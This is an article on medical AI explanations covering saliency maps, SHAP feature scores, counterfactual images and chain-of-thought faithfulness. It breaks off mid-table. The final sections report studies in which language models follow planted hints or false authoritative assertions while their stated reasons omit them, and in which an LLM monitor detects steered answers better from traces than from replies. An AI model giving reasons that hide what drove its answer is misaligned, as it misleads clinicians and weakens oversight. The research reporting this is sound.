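The physician sees a patch at the top left and nothing at the bottom right, even though the evidence against the diagnosis at the bottom right was stronger than the evidence for it at the top left. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because the maps located the named object less well without that step. They also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients, which in this example would show 0.6 at the bottom right and nothing at the top left. A physician who sees only the standard map can't tell how much evidence against pneumonia it leaves out, if any.

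The colours also don't show how strong the evidence is. Software usually rescales each map so that its highest value is the deepest red, and a map that peaks at 0.05 then looks the same as one that peaks at 0.5. A distinct highlighted patch doesn't mean that the model gave the diagnosis a high probability either. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a network assigned a probability above 99.99 per cent to "airliner". Grad-CAM's maps for "dog" and "cat" still marked the animals, although the network gave both labels almost no probability. They present this as a strength, because the method found the animals despite the tampering. For physicians, it means that software can draw a convincing map for a diagnosis to which the model gave a very low probability.

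Enlarging the grid limits how precise the patch can be. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, note that Grad-CAM's grid is typically 14 by 14 cells, while the X-ray is usually about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each cell therefore covers more than 20,000 pixels. On a film 35 centimetres wide, a cell is 2.5 centimetres across, and a nodule of one centimetre fills about an eighth of it. The software blends neighbouring cells to fill in the pixels between them, so the patch's smooth outline comes from the blending and doesn't trace the edge of anything in the lung.

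### Does the patch depend on what the model learned?

If a saliency map explains a model, it should change when what the model has learned is destroyed. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's internal numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. They also shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network on them. This network could memorise the false labels but did no better than guessing on new images. If a map for a CT scan looks the same when the model has been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot be explaining how the scan relates to its diagnosis.

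Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed. Its crisp pictures hardly changed when the network's numbers were random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's to get a sharper picture, also failed.

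Visual inspection was a poor way to judge the maps. In maps made with a method called integrated gradients, the bird in the photograph was still recognisable after several blocks of the network had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer resembled the original. Selvaraju and colleagues had earlier asked 54 crowd workers to compare two networks using their maps, and the workers correctly rated the more accurate network as more reliable. But the maps that did best in that experiment came from Guided Grad-CAM. The two networks also differed in design, so the workers may have responded partly to differences unrelated to what either network had learned.

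Even a method that passes may describe the model only loosely. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images one at a time and recorded how much the model's score changed, which directly measures whether a patch matters. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM maps was 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The older methods they tested did worse, at 0.17 to 0.22, but even with Grad-CAM, a map could easily mark an area that hardly affects the score.

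### Does the patch land on the disease?

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two public sets of chest X-rays. One set, of 10,675 films, had outlines of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The other, of 14,863 films, had boxes around areas of pneumonia. The score below rises as a map covers more of the marked area and falls as it colours more outside that area, with 1 for a perfect map.

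| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| The same average outline for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| A network trained to find the location | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row is the most informative. Arun and colleagues averaged the marked areas in their training and validation films and used that average as the "map" for every patient. It contains no information about the individual patient, yet it did better on pneumonia than Grad-CAM and every other method except XRAI. Pneumonia tends to appear in similar parts of a film, so a highlighted patch in a plausible place is weak evidence that the model found the disease there.

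XRAI scores whole regions instead of single pixels and was the best at finding the disease. But its maps changed too little when Arun and colleagues scrambled the network, so it failed the randomisation test on both sets of films. A map can evidently highlight the disease without depending much on what the model learned. Guided Backpropagation passed this test, although it had failed in the 2018 study. Arun and colleagues used different images and counted a method as passing if scrambling changed a map as much as switching to another patient's film would, so whether a method passes depends partly on the threshold researchers choose.

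They also trained the same type of network twice from different random starting points and compared the maps. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, XRAI scored 0.64 for pneumothorax and the worst method scored 0.18. Two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.98. Some of the disagreement between maps may reflect real differences between the networks, because two classifiers can reach the same label in different ways. A hospital that installs a retrained version of its model may see the highlighted patches move even if the labels stay the same.

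In a 2022 *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper, Saporta and colleagues compared maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings. Two radiologists outlined the findings as a reference, and a separate group outlined them again to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method. Its maps overlapped the reference on average 27 per cent less than the second group's outlines did, and their hottest point fell inside the reference outline 29 per cent less often. These figures come from films on which the model had correctly detected the finding, and a physician doesn't know in advance which films those are.

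The results behind the average varied widely between findings. For lung lesions, which are often small, the maps' overlap with the reference was 76 per cent worse than the radiologists'. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the classifier was excellent, with an AUROC of 0.97, but the map's hottest point fell on the device in only 36 per cent of cases. For consolidation, the white shadow that pneumonia often causes, the maps' overlap was 56 per cent better than the radiologists'. So the red patch on the woman's film may well lie on a real shadow. Saporta and colleagues left pneumonia itself out of the test because it is a clinical diagnosis that can't be made from an X-ray alone.

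When the highlighted patch misses the disease, either the model or the map may be at fault. If a model relies on a hospital's marker in the corner of the film, a faithful map, which shows what actually produced the output, will highlight that corner. But an inaccurate map can highlight the same corner even when the model is sound. Saporta and colleagues could not separate these possibilities, so their results don't show that the models were using the wrong parts of the film.

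Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) report a more favourable result in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*. They recorded where five radiologists looked on chest X-rays and found that, on one of their measures, Grad-CAM maps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched each other. This shows that the maps can be plausible to an expert, but it does not test their faithfulness, because a map could follow a radiologist's gaze closely while the model used something else.

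### Maps for newer image models

Most of these tests used convolutional networks, but many newer image models are transformers, which cut an image into patches and calculate how much each patch should draw on the others. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation test to the maps of a transformer designed for patch-by-patch explanation, and the maps changed a great deal, as they should. The images were not medical, so the result doesn't show whether such maps would find disease.

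*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, published in July 2025, compared a transformer for three-dimensional scans with an older type of network that used Grad-CAM. A radiologist rated 150 of the older network's maps without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 marked the correct slice of the scan, and none pointed accurately to the core of the lesion. The transformer's developers had an interest in a poor result for the older network, and only one radiologist rated the maps. But a map that misses the correct slice doesn't help a physician find a lesion, and the result suggests that Grad-CAM's problems with precision may be worse in three dimensions.

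People still rely on these maps despite the test results. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review from July 2026, found that explainability dominated the studies it covered, while few addressed uncertainty or clinical trust. It warns that heat maps can be unstable, change depending on how software prepares the image, and highlight regions that correlate with the label but aren't evidence of disease.

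Gradient methods also need access to a model's internals, so a physician who uploads a film to a commercial language model can't make a saliency map herself. Any description the model gives of where it "looked" is generated text, like the rest of its answer.

### What a physician may infer from a patch

A highlighted patch outside the lungs is a good reason to doubt a pneumonia label, because the model may have relied on a shortcut. A patch over the lungs is much weaker evidence that the label is right. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in 100 pneumonia labels depend on a shortcut, and that the patch falls outside the lungs for 6 of those 10 and, because maps are imprecise, for 9 of the other 90. A patch outside the lungs then raises the chance of a shortcut from 10% to 40% (6 of 15), while a patch over the lungs lowers it to about 5% (4 of 85).

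A patch outside the lungs then raises the chance of a shortcut from 10 per cent to 40 per cent (6 of 15). That justifies a second look at the film but doesn't prove that anything is wrong. A patch inside the lungs lowers the chance to about 5 per cent (4 of 85), which is some reassurance but doesn't show that the patient has pneumonia, because a model can mistake one disease for another without using a shortcut. For example, fluid from heart failure can also cast a shadow over the lower lung, and a patch on that shadow fits either diagnosis.

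Saliency maps also highlight regions when the model's label is wrong. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a 2024 study of tuberculosis screening, includes maps for five X-rays that the model correctly called abnormal and five that it wrongly called abnormal, and both sets have highlighted regions. Grad-CAM and XRAI mostly marked similar areas on these X-rays, but occasionally differed in the size and intensity of the highlighting.

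Some shortcuts aren't confined to one part of the image. A portable machine can change the contrast of the whole film, and if the classifier responds to this, the map may show no warning patch outside the lungs. In the woman's case, the physician can't tell from the map whether the portable machine raised the score of 0.87. The physician could also ask for the heart failure map, if the classifier covers that diagnosis. If both maps mark the same shadow, they won't help the physician choose between the two diagnoses.

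She should also find out whether the coloured area is a saliency map. Some software instead uses a separate network trained on outlines of disease, as in the last row of the pneumothorax table, and Arun and colleagues recommend this when the aim is to find an abnormality. Such an outline is a second prediction, with an error rate that a hospital can measure, and it doesn't explain why the classifier chose its label.

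### The "false hope" critique and the case for audits

The best-known critique is by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They reject the argument that explanations will earn clinicians' trust and make a model's decisions transparent, at least for decisions about single patients. A saliency map can falsely reassure a physician because the red patch shows only which area influenced the model, and she supplies the reason herself. She sees a shadow under the patch, knows that pneumonia causes such shadows, and concludes that the model reasoned as she did. The model may have responded to the edge of the heart, or to a texture that no human would notice, in the same part of the film.

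Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation, on the developer's own data and elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published the same year, Babic and colleagues similarly warned about rules that would require after-the-fact explanations of models nobody can follow. Babic and colleagues call what users gain from such explanations "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

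The critique is convincing about single patients, and the tests above support it. But its remedy is also limited. As with the sepsis model, an average can be wrong for some patients, and even separate results for each patient group don't show what a model did with a particular film.

A slightly less accurate model that physicians can follow might help patients more than a more accurate one that physicians ignore or misapply because they can't follow it. This supports using models simple enough to read directly, such as a score that adds points for age and blood pressure. It gives little support to heat maps, which leave the underlying model as hard to follow as before.

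Saliency maps are useful for auditing models. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses, and it got 82 per cent right on a new test set. Grad-CAM maps showed that it was relying on faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the training images and found that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. When they retrained the network with more female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, its accuracy rose to 90 per cent.

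Saporta and colleagues similarly accept that saliency methods have helped people develop and understand models, but do not consider them reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. A few misplaced patches matter less to an auditor, who can look at hundreds of maps and then test whatever they suggest. For example, if the maps for many false alarms highlight the same corner of the film, a hospital can cover that corner on all its test films and run the classifier again. If the labels change, the classifier was using the corner as a shortcut, whether or not the maps were accurate. The saliency method still needs to pass the randomisation test, because hundreds of maps that don't depend on the model are no more informative than one.

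## What do feature scores and counterfactuals say about a prediction?

The risk score that put the woman's chance of needing intensive care at 4 per cent came with a reason, her normal pulse. Software finds such reasons by calculating feature scores, which measure how much each input moved a prediction from a baseline. It can also search for a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that would have changed the output. A model with two inputs can show how both work.

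### One patient, two explanations

In another invented case, a 70-year-old man has an infection and a blood lactate of 3.0 millimoles per litre. Lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen, among other causes. The hospital's model estimates his risk of needing intensive care within a day from his age and lactate alone:

log-odds = −6 + 0.05 × age + 0.8 × lactate

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and the risk is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds)). This man's log-odds are −6 + 3.5 + 2.4 = −0.1, which gives a risk of about 48 per cent. The model's alert threshold is 30 per cent, so his physician gets an alert.

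The feature scores compare him with an average patient, aged 60 with a lactate of 1.5, whose log-odds are −1.8 (a risk of 14 per cent). Each score is the difference between the two patients' values for an input, multiplied by the model's weight for that input.

| Input | Average patient | This patient | Weight | Feature score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 | 70 | 0.05 | +0.5 |
| Lactate | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 | +1.2 |

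The scores account for the whole gap, since −1.8 + 0.5 + 1.2 = −0.1. In the counterfactual, his lactate is 2.0, his log-odds are −0.9 and his risk is about 29 per cent, just too low for an alert.

### Would lowering the lactate help?

These numbers don't show that lowering this man's lactate would lower his risk. The model learned that patients with high lactate needed intensive care more often, largely because the illness that raised their lactate also made them deteriorate. If a machine filtered the lactate out of his blood but left the infection untreated, the model's estimate would fall from 48 to 29 per cent, but he would be as ill as before. Antibiotics and fluids might lower both his lactate and his real risk, but physicians learn that from trials of those treatments.

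The mistake is easier to see with oxygen. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) shows a counterfactual from a model that predicts deterioration on hospital wards. The model would move the patient out of the highest-risk group if their pulse and breathing were slower, their blood pressure were higher and they were receiving less oxygen. This makes sense as a description of the model, because clinicians give more oxygen to sicker patients. But a nurse who turned the oxygen down would improve the score and might harm the patient.

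Researchers can read scores the same way. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) used feature scores to look for "modifiable" factors in 233 patients. Two of the top factors were HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and the use of diabetes tablets. But the researchers defined remission as a low HbA1c without any glucose-lowering drugs, so these high scores partly reflect the definition. They say their design can't establish causes.

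Counterfactual explanations make more sense as advice when the goal is to change the decision itself. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an early statement of the idea, discusses using them to understand automated decisions, contest them and alter future ones. Someone refused a loan may be able to change the lender's decision by paying off a debt, which is what he wants. But a patient wants to recover, so a lower risk score helps him only if his condition has improved too.

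Feature scores are still useful when a physician has information about an input that the model lacks. The woman's physician knows about the beta-blocker, so the score for her pulse is a good reason to discount the 4 per cent, although it can't show what the risk should have been.

### How the Shapley value divides a prediction

The calculation was simple because the model adds up its inputs. In most models, the effect of one input depends on the others. This happens even in the lactate example if the software explains the risk in per cent instead of log-odds:

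| Order of replacement | Start | After one input | After both | Effect of age | Effect of lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, then lactate | 14.2% | 21.4% | 47.5% | 7.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Lactate, then age | 14.2% | 35.4% | 47.5% | 12.1 points | 21.2 points |

The Shapley value, which comes from the mathematics of dividing a team's winnings among its players, settles this by averaging over every possible order. Age gets 9.6 percentage points and lactate 23.7, which together make up the rise of 33.3. With F as the set of all inputs and v(S) as the expected prediction when the software knows only the inputs in a subset S, the general formula for input i is:

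φᵢ = the sum, over every subset S of F that leaves out i, of [|S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

|S| is the number of inputs in S, and an exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, down to 1. The last bracket is what input i adds to the subset S. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

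Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to machine learning under the name SHAP. They proved that, among methods that add up one score per input, only the Shapley value meets three conditions. The scores must sum to the model's output, and an absent input must score zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, that input's score must not fall.

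A model with 55 inputs has about 36 quadrillion input subsets, so software usually relies on approximations or on shortcuts for particular types of model. The proof also doesn't specify how to calculate v(S), and the method chosen can change what a physician sees.

### Baselines and correlated inputs

Suppose the software compares the man with the hospital's intensive care patients, who average 72 years of age and a lactate of 3.5. Their log-odds are 0.4, a risk of 60 per cent. His age now scores −0.1 and his lactate −0.4. His risk is still 48 per cent, but his lactate of 3.0, which raised it in the earlier display, now lowers it. A physician therefore can't interpret a feature score without knowing whom the baseline represents. In SHAP, the baseline is normally the average prediction over a set of background patients. Brown and colleagues, who used a related method, took the median of 100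 randomly chosen training cases.

Correlated inputs cause a less visible problem. To calculate v(S), the software must fill in the inputs that S leaves out. The interventional method takes their values from any background patient, while the conditional method uses only patients who resemble this one on the inputs in S. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two methods' results agree only when the inputs are independent, and can otherwise differ greatly.

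For example, suppose the software also receives the man's bicarbonate, which tends to fall as lactate rises, but the model gives it a weight of zero. In the extreme case where lactate and bicarbonate can be calculated exactly from each other and neither depends on age, the interventional method gives lactate 1.2 and bicarbonate 0. The conditional method gives each of them 0.6, because both provide the same information. A physician who saw the conditional scores might suspect a laboratory error and repeat the bicarbonate test, but a new result could not change the prediction. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example to argue that conditional scores can mislead.

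The interventional method has its own weakness, because it combines values that never occur together, such as a very high lactate with a normal bicarbonate. The training data contain no such patients, so the model's output for them may be meaningless. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right method depends on the purpose. The interventional method suits a physician who wants to know which inputs drove an alert, because that is a question about the model. A researcher looking for signs of a disease may care more about which measurements carry information, whether or not the model used them.

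### Searching for the smallest change

A counterfactual search also depends on choices that the physician may not see. If x is the patient's data, f(x) the model's output and x′ an altered version of the data, the software looks for:

the x′ with the smallest distance from x, such that f(x′) falls on the other side of the threshold and x′ is plausible

Finding the smallest change requires a scale, since a year of age and a unit of lactate are not directly comparable. Different scales give different answers, and several of them are correct for this man.

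| Change | Age | Lactate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 3.0 | 48% |
| Lactate only | 70 | 2.0 | 29% |
| Age only | 55 | 3.0 | just under 30% |
| Both | 62 | 2.5 | 29% |

None of the altered patients in the table would have triggered the alert. A display that shows only the change in lactate could make lactate look like the only cause. Developers often set the software to keep age fixed, because nobody can become younger. That is reasonable, but it removes the counterfactuals that are obviously not advice, so the physician sees only those that look like advice.

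Counterfactuals need to be plausible because the software could otherwise lower one measurement and leave related ones at values that no real patient would have. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (2026) asks for counterfactuals that are physiologically possible and preserve legitimate correlations. It also says that they turn a model's behaviour into "actionable levers". This overstates their use, because a plausible counterfactual can still involve giving a breathless patient less oxygen. Brown and colleagues used a method that takes replacement values from other patients' records and changes as few inputs as possible. Its explanations changed three to five inputs per case.

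### Altering a scan until the classifier changes its answer

Changing one pixel of an X-ray means nothing medically, so image counterfactuals need a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. Developers usually train it to alter a scan so that the classifier gives a different answer, while keeping the scan realistic and close to the original. A physician can then compare the two versions, which could reveal shortcuts spread across the whole image that a Grad-CAM patch would probably miss.

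DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used altered X-rays to investigate COVID-19 classifiers built in the early months of the pandemic (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). They assembled training data in a common way, taking X-rays with COVID-19 from a collection of 408 films gathered from journal figures and websites, and X-rays without it from a collection of 112,120 films from one US hospital, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label. The classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on films from a Spanish region.

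To find out what differed, the researchers trained a generative model to make films without COVID-19 look like films with it, and the reverse. The model changed the whiteness of the lungs, as the disease does, but it also added or removed the letters marking the patient's left or right side and altered the image borders. Because it was trained on the films and not on the classifiers, its pictures showed shortcuts that a classifier could take. Still, the classifiers' answers reliably changed on the altered films.

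DeGrave and colleagues then tested individual features by hand. They swapped the side markers between a film with COVID-19 and a film without it. The classifier's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 on the first film and rose by a factor of about a million on the second. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four raised the odds on the second film by more than the markers did. The marker swap confirms that the classifier responded to the markers, which the generated images alone could not prove, but these extreme effects come from a single pair of films.

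Some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, also carried over to the Spanish films. A test at another hospital can therefore miss a shortcut that also works on that hospital's films. This weakens the argument by Ghassemi and colleagues that thorough validation can replace explanations, and is a good reason to audit models with counterfactual images as well as test them at other hospitals.

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) later audited five skin-cancer classifiers, including two smartphone apps, using pairs of altered photographs. In each pair, the classifier labelled one photograph benign and the other malignant. Two dermatologists independently reviewed thousands of these pairs, without knowing which photograph was which, and recorded what differed.

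Darker pigment in the mole was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and dermatologists also treat it as a warning sign. The classifiers also responded to the pinkness of the surrounding skin, but pinker images shifted one classifier's prediction towards benign and another's towards malignant. The researchers confirmed this by shifting the colour of 20,260 images, much as a change of lighting or camera settings would. In Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), the senior researcher, Su-In Lee, says that saliency maps are poorly suited to such features because the features overlap and differ in texture and tone.

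The audit also shows that these images are hard to interpret. As with the man's lactate and age, lightening the mole and changing the skin around it might each reverse the same classification, so a single pair of images doesn't show everything the classifier uses. Darker surrounding skin often accompanied a malignant label, but the images don't show whether the difference was in skin tone or lighting. The dermatologists could record only differences they noticed and could describe.

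### How an altered image can mislead

A generative model can make changes to an image that don't affect the classifier. If it blurs a small blood vessel while redrawing an X-ray, a physician may conclude that the vessel mattered to the prediction. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues modified their method to discourage irrelevant changes, and they discarded images that had visible artefacts or lacked the intended effect on the classifier. A physician who sees a single unscreened image at the bedside doesn't have these safeguards.

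Small findings are especially difficult to alter in a counterfactual image. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) altered chest X-rays well for an enlarged heart but had trouble with atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. They attribute this partly to their model reconstructing the films imperfectly. If an altered image is unrealistic, the classifier's training data may have included nothing like it, so its output for that image is weak evidence of how it classifies real films.

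A realistic counterfactual image can still be misinterpreted. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) reports that eye specialists could hardly tell counterfactual images of the retina from real ones. It suggests showing patients with diabetic eye disease the effects of good or poor glucose control on their own retina. But a classifier trained on labelled photographs has learned how healthy and diseased eyes differ, not how one person's eye will respond to treatment. A patient could mistake a realistic image for a forecast more easily than a crude one.

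Studies with readers have so far mainly tested whether the explanations look right. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) explained changes in a classifier's answer in words, such as radiological findings, instead of pictures, and found that its top concepts agreed with radiologists' assessments. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) designed its counterfactual images for people without medical training. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (September 2026) still left to future work whether clinicians find such images useful for auditing. If a radiologist agrees that an altered X-ray looks like pneumonia, that is weak evidence that she can use it to predict when the classifier will fail.

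### Which explanations do clinicians prefer?

Brown and colleagues compared three types of explanation in a study of 39 nurses and physicians at two US academic centres. Attribution explanations gave feature scores, counterfactuals gave altered measurements, and rule-based explanations listed conditions sufficient for the alert. Each participant saw all three types for five patients and rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

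| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It improved my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the participant's list of important features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

(The statements are paraphrases, and the last row is an average count per explanation.) Attribution did better on every measure, but after adjustment its lead on the ratings was only about a fifth of a point. When participants rated each type overall at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. Eighteen of the 39 wanted more than one type together, and 30 preferred a few top feature scores to a full list.

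These are preferences and self-reports. Nobody had to show that they understood an explanation, for instance by predicting how the model's output would change if one measurement changed. The feature scores were also easy to misread. A score of 4.5 for delivered oxygen meant that its effect was 4.5 standard deviations above the average effect of the other inputs, but a clinician could have read it as 4.5 percentage points of risk and still agreed that she understood it.

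The changes to participants' lists are better evidence, because they record something people did. They show that the explanations influenced clinicians, but not that the new lists were better. The researchers had also chosen patients in the top 5 per cent of predicted risk, adjusted some measurements to raise the risk further, and had an expert confirm that each case looked high-risk, so the alert was reasonable every time. Higher trust was appropriate in these five cases, but the ratings would have been the same if the explanations raised trust just as much when the alert was wrong.

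## Do a language model's stated reasons show why it gave an answer?

The language model in the emergency department gave four reasons for its answer that the woman had heart failure. Suppose they were swollen ankles, an old heart attack, high blood pressure and breathlessness that got worse when she lay flat. All four are in her notes, and a cardiologist would accept them. But the notes also contain a line from the ambulance crew, "probably heart failure", which the answer doesn't mention. The physician can't tell from the answer whether the model based it on the four findings or the crew's guess.

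### How a model writes a diagnosis and its reasons

A language model converts the text so far into numbers and runs them through many layers of calculation to get a probability for each possible next word. The software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model produces both the diagnosis "heart failure" and the reason "because her ankles are swollen" in this way. Nothing in the software records the calculation and translates it into prose.

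If a model gives its diagnosis before its reasons, the reasons can't have produced the diagnosis. Once "heart failure" is in the text, the model is likely to continue with reasons that fit it. Reasons written before the diagnosis, which researchers call a chain of thought, can influence it because they become part of the input for every later word. But they may have little effect if the notes had already made the model likely to answer "heart failure".

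Researchers have looked inside a model to compare its explanation of a calculation with how it did the calculation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on a stored pattern for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had reached the sum, its reply described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. That is a correct way to add, but the reply left out the stored pattern.

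Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output. It doesn't have to list every calculation. They had a language model classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the central claims depended on the chain of thought reflecting the real computation of the model that wrote it.

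### Planting a hint

Outsiders can't inspect most commercial models, so they change the input and see whether the answer changes. For example, they add "the correct answer is option B" to a question where B is wrong. If the answer changes to B and the stated reasons don't mention the hint, those reasons leave out what changed the answer.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tried this on three commercial models with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination.

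| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Chose the wrong answer in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

The second row is not very surprising, because a model trained to follow instructions will often accept what a user tells it. The third row matters more to a physician who relies on the stated reasons. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but this gave no protection, since it still followed the hint about as often as the other models did.

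In another test, the researchers had each model list up to five reasoning steps, with an exact quotation from the case for each. They then blacked out one quoted patient detail at a time and asked the model again. Only about 10 per cent of these removals changed the answer, which Afolabi and colleagues take as likely evidence that the stated reasons often played no part in the answer.

This is weaker evidence than the hint test, because examination cases usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A model that had relied on the swollen ankles could still diagnose heart failure from the old heart attack after the ankles were blacked out. The study also reports that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. But GPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct, and the overall accuracy of all three models fell slightly.

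Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also object to the hint test. They argue that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete but doesn't prove that the rest is false. By other measures, many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful, more than half of them for some models. Letting models generate more text also made them mention the hint more often, as much as 90 per cent of the time in some settings. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't help the woman's physician much, because four true reasons can still leave out the ambulance crew's guess, which is what the physician needs to know about.

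### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, called a trace, before their visible reply. In experiments from 2023, researchers put the right answer in the same position in every example. This cut older models' accuracy by as much as 36 per cent, and the models' explanations did not mention the pattern. When Afolabi and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with newer models, the models wrongly chose the favoured position in only 1 to 2 per cent of cases. However, Barez and colleagues report that two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged planted answers only about 25 and 39 per cent of the time, respectively.

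Linzmayer and Elhadad compared traces with replies in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026). They added one sentence supporting a wrong option to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence was either fabricated clinical evidence or a bare assertion that the option was correct. Two of the models, R1-14B and the larger OSS-120B, show their full traces, while GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, shows only its reply. The last two rows come from a subset of 1,153 questions.

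| | R1-14B | OSS-120B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after false evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Reply didn't mention the false evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Reply didn't mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

GPT-5.4 resisted false evidence much better than the smallest model, but it still chose the asserted answer about half the time, and its replies rarely mentioned the assertion. The open models' traces mentioned the added sentence in 81 to 98 per cent of cases. Traces are therefore much more informative than replies, but the companies that sell the most capable models withhold the full trace.

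The apparent speaker also mattered. Attributing an assertion to an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points, compared with only 4 points when it was attributed to the patient. The ambulance crew's guess might carry some of that authority, as might an old misdiagnosis that clinicians have copied from one progress note to the next.

Even a full trace can leave out something that influenced the answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 of R1-14B's traces that ended in the planted answer without mentioning the added sentence. They cut each trace short at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the added sentence, and let the model finish. The model often still gave the planted answer, so the trace had carried the sentence's influence without mentioning it. This supports Zaman and Srivastava's view that a chain of thought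 can be part of how a model reaches an answer and still omit where the answer came from.

The researchers then used another language model as a monitor to detect steered answers. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of clean answers, the monitor caught 78 per cent of the steered ones when it read the better open model's traces, but at most 32 per cent when it read only the replies. Both figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the monitor's instructions after studying the same data. If 10 in 100 replies had been steered, a monitor reading only the replies would catch about three of them and wrongly flag four or five clean ones.

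### Whom does a fluent explanation persuade?

An explanation can change people's decisions whether or not it is faithful. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The design and figures that follow are from the preprint.

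An image classifier made the diagnoses. Participants saw its prediction alone, or with a Grad-CAM map, similar images, or a plain-language explanation by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that can read images. GPT-4V wrote the explanation after the classifier had chosen a label, so the explanation could not have been the reason for the diagnosis.

Each layperson judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The classifier labelled ten of them correctly. With its help, average accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent, but the effect depended on whether the classifier was right.

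| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
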